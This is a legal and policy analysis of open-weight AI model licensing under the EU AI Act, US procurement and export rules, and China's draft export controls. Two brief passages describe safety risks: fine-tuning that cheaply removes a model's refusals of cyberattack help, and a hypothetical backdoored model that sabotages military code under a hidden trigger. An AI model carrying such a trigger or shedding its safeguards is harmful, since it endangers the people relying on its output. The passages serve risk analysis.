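Charging for access also disqualifies a model, even if access is free for academics but not businesses, or free below a certain scale. Requiring users to hand over personal data counts as payment, unless the developer needs the data strictly for security. But a developer can sell optional services alongside a free download. DeepSeek doesn't lose the exemption by charging for its API, because anyone can use the weights without it. A model available only through a paid API doesn't qualify, so Kimi K3.1 Pro couldn't have qualified during the twelve days before Moonshot released its weights, whatever its licence.

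### The MIT, Llama and Kimi K3 licences

The Commission's guidelines don't name any licences, so the results below are inferences from its examples.

| Licence | Likely result | Deciding term |
|---|---|---|
| MIT, Apache 2.0 | Qualifies | Only notices and similar conditions |
| Modified MIT (Kimi K2) | Unclear | Very large products must display the model's name |
| Llama Community License | Fails | The largest companies need a separate licence |
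| Kimi K3 License | Fails | Larger hosts need a separate agreement |
| GLM-5.3 licence | Probably fails | The largest hosts must pass a security review |
| MiniMax M2.7 licence | Fails | Commercial use needs authorisation |

An MIT model passes easily, provided that the developer also publishes the required information about its architecture and use.

Llama's limit of 700 million monthly users closely matches the Commission's third example. Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you?* also treats user thresholds that require additional licensing as disqualifying. The licence must give the same freedoms to everyone, so it doesn't matter that the limit affects only a handful of companies. Another problem is that Llama 4's terms deny a licence to companies based in the EU.

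Kimi K3's licence fits the Commission's fourth example because it requires a separate agreement for a specific use, model hosting. Its threshold is based on revenue, which the Commission's examples don't mention. Moonshot has also asked the largest hosts for a share of their revenue, which looks like charging above a certain scale. The fourth example doesn't depend on a price, so it would still apply if Moonshot argued that the licence itself sets none.

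Kimi K2's licence is harder to classify. It only requires attribution, which the Commission permits, but the requirement applies once a product reaches a set number of users or amount of revenue. Because the product's owner needs no further permission, K2 has a reasonable claim to the exemption. Z.ai could defend GLM-5.3's review as a safety measure, although the review depends on the host's size rather than on whether the use is dangerous.

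### Models with systemic risk

The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes systemic risk if a model's training took more than 10^25 operations in total. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

The developer of such a model must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. Since developers plan their computing budgets in advance, this can mean notifying before training begins. They must also test the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, and reduce any systemic risks. In addition, they must report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

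These duties apply to open-weight models because publishing a model's architecture can replace some of the documentation but doesn't make the model less dangerous.

The duties are also harder to meet after an open release. Under the Act, developers are expected to keep reducing risks throughout a model's life, and the Commission can ask for a recall, but a developer can't change or retrieve downloaded copies. It would also have to rely on hosts, users and the press to learn of incidents. Developers therefore have to do most of the useful work to reduce risks before they release the weights.

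Kimi K3 probably falls in this class. If it uses about 104 billion parameters for each token, as K3.1 Pro does, and training takes six operations per parameter per token, its training would pass 10^25 operations after 16 trillion tokens. Moonshot very likely used more, since Thinking Machines used 45 trillion for Inkling. If so, Moonshot would have the same EU duties even if it had released K3 under the MIT licence.

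The licence matters mainly for models trained with between 10^23 and 10^25 operations. DeepSeek-V3.2, which has an MIT licence, falls in this range by Epoch AI's estimate of 4.2 × 10^24 operations.

A developer above the threshold can argue that its model isn't advanced enough to pose systemic risks. The standard rises as the best models improve, so a developer of open-weight models could argue that its model lags behind closed ones. The Commission would look at benchmark scores and at how far the model's training compute exceeds the threshold. K3's developer would have a weak case, because K3 beat the best closed models on some tests at launch. Safeguards wouldn't exempt a developer from the duties, since the Commission counts them as ways of reducing the risk, not as proof that there is none.

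### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

A company that fine-tunes another developer's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the fine-tuning significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than a third as much compute as training the original model.

If fine-tuners can't find out or estimate how much compute the original model took to train, they use a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. This is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations if the original model has systemic risk, and about 3.3 × 10^22 if it doesn't.

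Suppose an insurance company fine-tunes DeepSeek-V3.2 on one billion tokens of claims. The model uses about 37 billion parameters for each token.

- A third of the original compute is 4.2 × 10^24 / 3 = 1.4 × 10^24 operations.
- The fine-tuning takes 6 × 37 billion × 1 billion = 2.2 × 10^20 operations.

The company is below the limit by a factor of about 6,300 and would have to train on 6.3 trillion tokens to reach it. Each token takes as many operations in this kind of fine-tuning as in the original training, so the rule in effect depends on whether the company used more than a third as many tokens as DeepSeek did.

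The European Commission gives the six-operations formula for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, whereas V3.2 uses only some of them. Counting only the active parameters fits the guidelines' more general method, which adds up the operations the computer actually performs. Even if the company counted all of the model's roughly 670 billion parameters, the estimate for the fine-tuning would be 4 × 10^21 operations, about 1/350 of the limit.

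If the company had no estimate of DeepSeek's compute, its limit would be the fallback figure of 3.3 × 10^22 operations, or about 150 billion tokens, which is 42 times lower than one third of DeepSeek's actual compute. The fallback is nearly always stricter because it is based on a model that only just reached the legal threshold. Large-scale fine-tuners should therefore try to estimate the original compute. This is often possible for open-weight models, whose parameter counts are public, if the developer has also disclosed the number of training tokens.

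Most companies will stay well below either limit. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes fine-tuners that become providers as exceptional cases. A fine-tuner that does become a provider has duties only for its modification. It must document what it changed, apply a copyright policy to the new data and summarise that data. But if the original model has systemic risk, the modified one does too, and the fine-tuner also takes on the systemic-risk duties.

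A fine-tuner could also turn a model without systemic risk into one with it, because the original model's compute counts towards the new model's total. A company starting from V3.2 would pass 10^25 operations after adding 5.8 × 10^24.

Cursor may already be over the one-third limit. If Kimi K2.5 accounted for a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2, as Cursor has said, Cursor's own training used three times as much compute as K2.5's, or nine times the limit. Composer 2's total training compute would also exceed 10^25 operations if K2.5 used more than 2.5 × 10^24. Epoch AI's estimate for V3.2 is well above that figure.

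This isn't conclusive, because Cursor's figure may include the compute it used to generate attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning. For models without systemic risk, the guidelines count only compute that contributes directly to updating the weights. Cursor could also argue that a coding model isn't general-purpose. But the case suggests that the Commission's remark in July 2025 that few modifications would meet the criterion may already be out of date for the largest fine-tuning projects.

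### Is compute a good measure of changed risk?

A small amount of fine-tuning can make a model much more dangerous. Someone who trains a model to stop refusing requests for help with cyberattacks may need only a tiny fraction of the original compute, so the one-third rule wouldn't make them a provider. But a company that trains a model on trillions of tokens of Finnish and Estonian could exceed the one-third threshold without making the model any more dangerous.

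The 10^25 threshold has a similar weakness, in that capable models can fall below it. DeepSeek-R1 came close to the best closed models of its time with less than half that much compute. Distillation makes the problem worse, because the compute used to train the teacher doesn't count towards the student's total. As training methods improve, more models as capable as today's best will fall below 10^25, and the systemic-risk duties won't apply to them unless the Commission designates them.

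The European Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. The main advantage of using compute is that developers can estimate it before training, when there is no model to test. Small companies can also tell clearly whether the duties apply to them, whereas a rule based on changed risk would require everyone who fine-tunes a model to test it for dangerous abilities first.

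For small but dangerous modifications, the Commission could rely on the underlying test of whether systemic risk has changed significantly, instead of the one-third indicator. It could also hold the original developer responsible. The guidelines justify the one-third limit partly because the original developer can't reasonably foresee the effects of such a large modification. This implies that developers of systemic-risk models should anticipate smaller ones, including fine-tuning that removes safeguards with little compute. OpenAI's tests of deliberately altered versions of gpt-oss show one way to do this.

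### Uncertainty about threshold licences

Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) warned that more developers were calling licences "open-source" while adding terms for large companies, and that it was unclear which restrictions the EU would accept. The Commission's guidelines settled the question for user thresholds like Llama's, at least for enforcement. They came out a year before Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai introduced their revenue thresholds, and they don't directly address attribution rules that apply only to large products.

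Whether a licence qualifies for the exemption also affects companies that build on the model. Moonshot will have to give technical documentation to a European software company that builds on Kimi K2 unless the model's licence qualifies, though for the original K2 this duty may not apply until August 2027. A stricter licence can therefore entitle a business to more information than a permissive one.

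Enforcement has not yet resolved these doubts. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Huxiu reports that the requests went to more than 30 providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Commission hasn't published the full list, so outsiders can't tell whether Moonshot or DeepSeek received one. In November, the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

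A company that needs documentation for a model with a threshold licence should first ask the developer whether it is relying on the exemption. If the answer is unconvincing, the company can contact the AI Office through its channel for businesses that build on other companies' models.

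## How do the United States and China restrict models by origin?

American and Chinese officials have begun to treat models differently depending on their country of origin, and one American bill would extend this to any model made from a Chinese one. The EU's rules apply equally to Chinese and American models.

A permissive licence offers no protection against such laws. Under the MIT licence, the rights holder agrees not to object to what users do with its work, but governments are not party to that agreement and can still refuse to buy a product or forbid its sale. These laws apply even if nobody owns a copyright in model weights, and they can cover models derived in ways that licences probably don't reach, such as distillation.

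### From the AI Action Plan to Kimi K3

The U.S. Senate's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025), a bill introduced nine days after DeepSeek released R1, would have banned imports of Chinese AI technology. Congress didn't pass it.

In *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, the White House called for leading American open-weight models, partly because they could become global standards in business and research, but it left each developer to decide whether to release its weights. The plan also told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to study Chinese models for censorship and agreement with the Chinese government's positions.

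After Kimi K3 came out in July 2026 and the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Claude, stronger measures were discussed. One was placement on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of organisations that Americans may not supply with controlled goods, software or technology without an export licence. But a listing doesn't stop Americans from downloading what the organisation publishes. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025, under the name Zhipu, and customers of Vercel's gateway still started using its GLM-5.2 model.

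Treasury sanctions would go further, because they generally forbid Americans to do any business with a sanctioned company. A large cloud provider could no longer sign the agreement that K3's licence requires. A permissive licence would help somewhat, because a company hosting an MIT-licensed model needs no such agreement, though lawyers might disagree about whether using a sanctioned company's files counts as dealing with it.

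Another approach is to make hosts liable for harm caused by the Chinese models they offer. This would affect everyone who rents access to those models, but not a company or criminal group that runs them on its own servers.

By mid-October, the US government had put no Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026). Zhou describes a narrower policy of procurement bans and support for American open models, alongside the closed laboratories' own defences against distillation. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports on a September bill that would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

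### The position in December 2026

American businesses can still download, modify and sell Chinese open-weight models. The main legal restrictions on their use apply to defence and intelligence agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) reports that section 1532 of the act bars the Defense Department from using or acquiring AI from DeepSeek and its parent company, High Flyer, or from certain countries. Legis1 lists the countries as China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, and notes that the department can grant waivers case by case for research and national security work. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* reported that the act also bars intelligence agencies from using DeepSeek.

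A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November restricts Chinese companies' ability to rent advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. Chinese developers need access to such chips for their next models. The department's export-control bureau says the rule should stop Chinese companies from using remote access to get around the limits on shipping chips to China (BIS, 2026).

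Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule that requires anyone who exports or transfers an advanced chip to have a licence if they know it will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. A company counts as Chinese if its headquarters or its ultimate parent's headquarters are in China, so a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba would count. The rule also covers companies from other countries under American arms embargoes.

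The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the values it processes. An Nvidia H200 chip has about 15,800 units, so a data centre, or a group of linked ones, can provide these companies with about 760 of them before the rule applies.

A data centre within the limit has plenty of chips for serving customers, since Kimi K3 needs about 16, but it is much less useful for training. Running at 40% of their top speed in 16-bit arithmetic, 760 H200s would take almost 13 months to perform 10^25 operations, and Moonshot probably used more operations than that for K3. Data centres already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence.

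This rule could delay or weaken future Chinese models, though it doesn't forbid anyone to use a Chinese model. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes Chinese developers as under pressure from the government and American competitors. Under the formula relating compute to the time gap, halving a follower's effective compute adds about three and a half months to its lag if the leaders' compute grows tenfold each year. The actual effect depends on how much of their computing power Chinese developers rent abroad.

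The Commerce rule also abolished an export-control category for model weights that the Biden administration had created in January 2025. The department had said in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule that created the category.

The Treasury and the White House science office have also considered making companies state on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story. The story gives the example of Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. The aim is to discourage such use without a ban that would anger industry or Beijing. It wasn't clear in November whether the idea had much support within the administration.

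### The Senate's definition of a derivative model

The Senate's version of the defence act for 2027 contains a much broader rule on model lineage than current law does. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) explains that AI proposals often end up in this act because it is one of the few bills Congress has to pass every year.

The Senate Armed Services Committee reported its version, *Senate Bill 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026), on 15 June. According to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026), the full House had passed its own version by mid-October, but the Senate's had passed only in committee. The two chambers have to agree on a single text, so the provisions below could still change or be dropped.

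Current law names two Chinese companies. Section 1651 would add ten more: Baidu, Zhipu, Moonshot, 01.AI, MiniMax, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei, ByteDance and Xiaomi. It would also cover any derivative of these companies' models.

A derivative model is one whose weights, parameters or training outputs are "derived in whole or in material part" from another model. The definition lists fine-tuning, quantisation, distillation, merging and "any other adaptation technique". The table compares what this definition covers with what the licences cover.

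| Model | What it takes from a Chinese model | Do the Chinese developer's licence terms apply? | Does the Senate text apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantised copy of GLM-5.2 | All the weights, stored less precisely | Yes | Yes |
| Cursor's Composer 2 | Kimi K2.5's weights, trained further | Yes | Yes |
| Adapter for Qwen3.8-27B, published alone | No weights, but it works only with Qwen | Probably not | Probably |
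| Thinking Machines' Inkling | Training data from Kimi K2.5 | Probably not | Only if the part is "material" |

The bill doesn't define "material". Thinking Machines used only a small fraction of Inkling's compute for the fine-tuning that included Kimi's data, which suggests that Kimi's contribution wasn't material. But a small amount of fine-tuning can greatly change a model's behaviour, so the Defense Department could decide that it was. The question matters to many American developers because generating training examples with a permissively licensed Chinese model is cheap and doesn't violate the licence.

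The Senate text also treats further training differently from EU law, under which a company that fine-tunes a model heavily enough becomes its provider. Under the Senate text, Composer 2 would remain a derivative of a Chinese model however much training Cursor added. A model at the end of a long chain of fine-tunes would also count as a derivative of the first, as long as a material part of its weights still came from that model.

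The bill treats Chinese models more strictly than Chinese text. Section 1650 would require defence suppliers to cite the sources of AI outputs and flag foreign propaganda, but it expressly does not prohibit them from training on data from any source. A supplier could therefore train a model on Chinese state newspapers, but a model trained on Qwen's summaries of those newspapers might be prohibited.

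The definition of a "covered artificial intelligence company" includes any company, wherever it is based, that produces or provides derivatives of a Chinese company's models. Read literally, it would cover Cursor because of Composer 2. It would also cover an American cloud provider that offered a quantised copy of a DeepSeek model, but not one that offered only DeepSeek's original weights, because the original isn't a derivative. The effect of being covered would depend partly on guidance that the bill would require the Secretary of Defense to issue. Current law only directs the Secretary to consider issuing it.

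A lineage rule is hard to enforce when more than two-thirds of the models on Hugging Face have no declared base model. Section 1652 would require suppliers to submit a machine-readable list of components before the department signs, renews or extends a contract for anything that uses AI. The list would include the origin, lineage and licence of each model, and the origin and lineage of each dataset. Suppliers would also have to be able to deliver an updated list within 48 hours of a request.

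The department could check some of these claims by comparing weights. Distillation doesn't copy weights, so for claims about distillation the department would mostly have to rely on suppliers' honesty and on the penalties for lying to the government.

### One product and three buyers

Suppose an American software company fine-tunes GLM-5.2 to draft aircraft maintenance reports and runs the model on its own servers. The company sells the product first to an airline, then to a civilian federal agency and finally to the Air Force.

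| Buyer | Current law | If the Senate text became law |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | The company may sell the product | No change |
| Civilian agency | Section 1532 doesn't apply, but the agency may have its own rules | No change |
| Air Force | GLM-5.2 itself appears to be barred; the fine-tune is arguable | The fine-tune is barred without a waiver, and the company must list its lineage |

The company can sell to the airline because Z.ai's MIT licence permits it. If the administration adopted its disclosure idea, the company or the airline might have to mention GLM on its website. Even without that rule, the airline's lawyers may ask about the model's origin, particularly if the airline does defence work itself.

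The civilian agency has more freedom than the Air Force because section 1532 and the Senate's amendments to it concern the Defense Department. The company should still ask before bidding, since an agency can have a policy against Chinese models even when no law requires one.

It is unclear whether current law allows the Air Force sale. GLM-5.2 comes from China, but an American company made the fine-tuned version, and the current section does not define derivative models. The Senate text would remove the doubt. Neither the MIT licence nor running the model entirely on American machines would make a difference.

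The company could offer the Air Force a second version built on an American base model and trained on the same maintenance reports. If GLM-5.2 helped to write those reports, the company would have to replace them, or the new model could count as distilled from GLM-5.2. The second version might still not be enough, because the company could remain a covered company as long as it kept selling the GLM version to airlines.

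### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas, but not giving foreigners access to it through a website, app or API.

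The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers and provides a simplified licensing procedure for new open-source exports. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that, until a final list takes effect, developers must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

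Because of the exemption, people who have downloaded GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro or Kimi K3 should not need to worry about Chinese export law. The American bill, by contrast, would apply to products that people make from those weights for years to come.

The effect on future models depends largely on how fast the simplified procedure is. A 60-day wait would have moved the release of K3.1 Pro's weights from early November to early January. Moonshot released them in November, after the government published the draft, so the interim rules evidently don't stop every major release, though they may not have applied to this one.

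The draft also gives developers a reason to keep their weights private. A company with a restricted model could sell API access abroad without a licence but would need one to publish the weights. It might also need one to install an unreleased model on an American partner's servers, which could complicate agreements such as DigitalOcean's early access to Moonshot's models. A slow or unpredictable licensing process would add to the financial reasons developers already have to prefer their own API.

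### Security and dependence against cost and competition

Two committees of the House of Representatives made the fullest official case for restrictions in a joint report on 20 November. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) lists five findings. Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy, often in ways that are hard to track. Businesses choose them because of their cost, because they perform close to the frontier and are easy to customise, and because there is no competitive American alternative. Much of the models' apparent progress comes from capabilities taken from American models. The Chinese government promotes its country's models to make other countries dependent on them, and has begun to profit from this. The risks are growing as the models improve, partly because ordinary tests may miss differences in how they behave.

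The House Select Committee on China's announcement, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), leads with U.S. companies' dependence on Chinese models. The report's foreword compares the models to telecoms equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Congress's intelligence committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Removing it later took years and cost taxpayers billions of dollars.

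The comparison with replacing telecoms equipment is only partly convincing. Replacing that equipment means sending engineers to thousands of sites, whereas companies that access models through a gateway can switch easily. The comparison is closer for companies like Cursor that have built their own models on Chinese weights, since they would have to repeat expensive training. It is closest for companies that don't know what they are using. Many aren't sure which of their models are open-weight, so they can't quickly find and remove them.

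Dependence is also mostly a problem for access to future versions. Downloaded copies of GLM-5.2 would keep working, but the Chinese government could stop Z.ai from publishing GLM-6, or Z.ai could charge for it. K3's licence and the October draft make both more plausible than they were a year ago.

The strength of the security argument depends on how a model is used. A developer could train a model to behave normally except in rare circumstances, such as when it is writing code for a military system, and testers who don't know the trigger would probably miss it. The committees' findings don't show that any Chinese developer has done this. For the Air Force, even a small chance of such sabotage may justify a ban, because the harm could be severe and the Chinese military would have a clear motive. A hotel chain that uses Qwen to answer questions about check-in times faces a much smaller risk.

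Opponents of broad restrictions argue that cheap Chinese models limit what everyone else can charge, including developers of other open-weight models, so a ban would raise prices even for companies that have never used a Chinese model. The July open letter made a similar argument.

A ban would also be hard to apply to models already in circulation, because nobody keeps a list of the copies. Criminals would keep theirs while law-abiding businesses deleted them, as Anthropic's Amodei has argued.

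Procurement rules avoid much of this difficulty because the government only has to decide what it buys, not find every copy, and it can make suppliers prove where a model came from. Disclosure requirements are weaker but would give officials a better idea of how much businesses rely on Chinese models, which the House committees say they lack. Either measure works better with a precise definition of lineage than with the Senate's undefined term "material part".

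### American substitutes

A company that must avoid Chinese lineage has several American models to choose from, though none as strong as the best Chinese ones.

| Model | Developer | Licence | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ergo | Amazon | Amazon's own | 84 days further behind closed models than Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Muse Glimmer | Meta | Apache 2.0 | Only 30 billion parameters |
| Gemma 4 | Google | Apache 2.0 | Older than the 2026 flagships from summer onwards |
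| gpt-oss | OpenAI | Apache 2.0 | Dates from August 2025 |
| Trinity | Arcee | OpenMDW-1.1 | Less widely known terms than MIT or Apache |
| Inkling | Thinking Machines | Apache 2.0 | Used training data from Kimi K2.5 |

Ergo came out eleven days after the House committees complained that America had no competitive open-weight model. It only partly answers the complaint, because it still trails Kimi and has a licence that each buyer has to read. Reflection, an American start-up, offers another option, Beam, whose terms buyers should also check.

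A buyer who wants an American model under a standard permissive licence therefore has to accept an older or smaller model, or Inkling with its partly Chinese training data. For the maintenance reports, a small model such as Muse Glimmer might be good enough after fine-tuning. A company that sells a coding agent to the Defense Department will probably have to choose between Ergo and a closed American model. Buyers who need only to avoid Chinese models can also consider European ones, such as the smaller Devstral models, which Mistral publishes under Apache 2.0.
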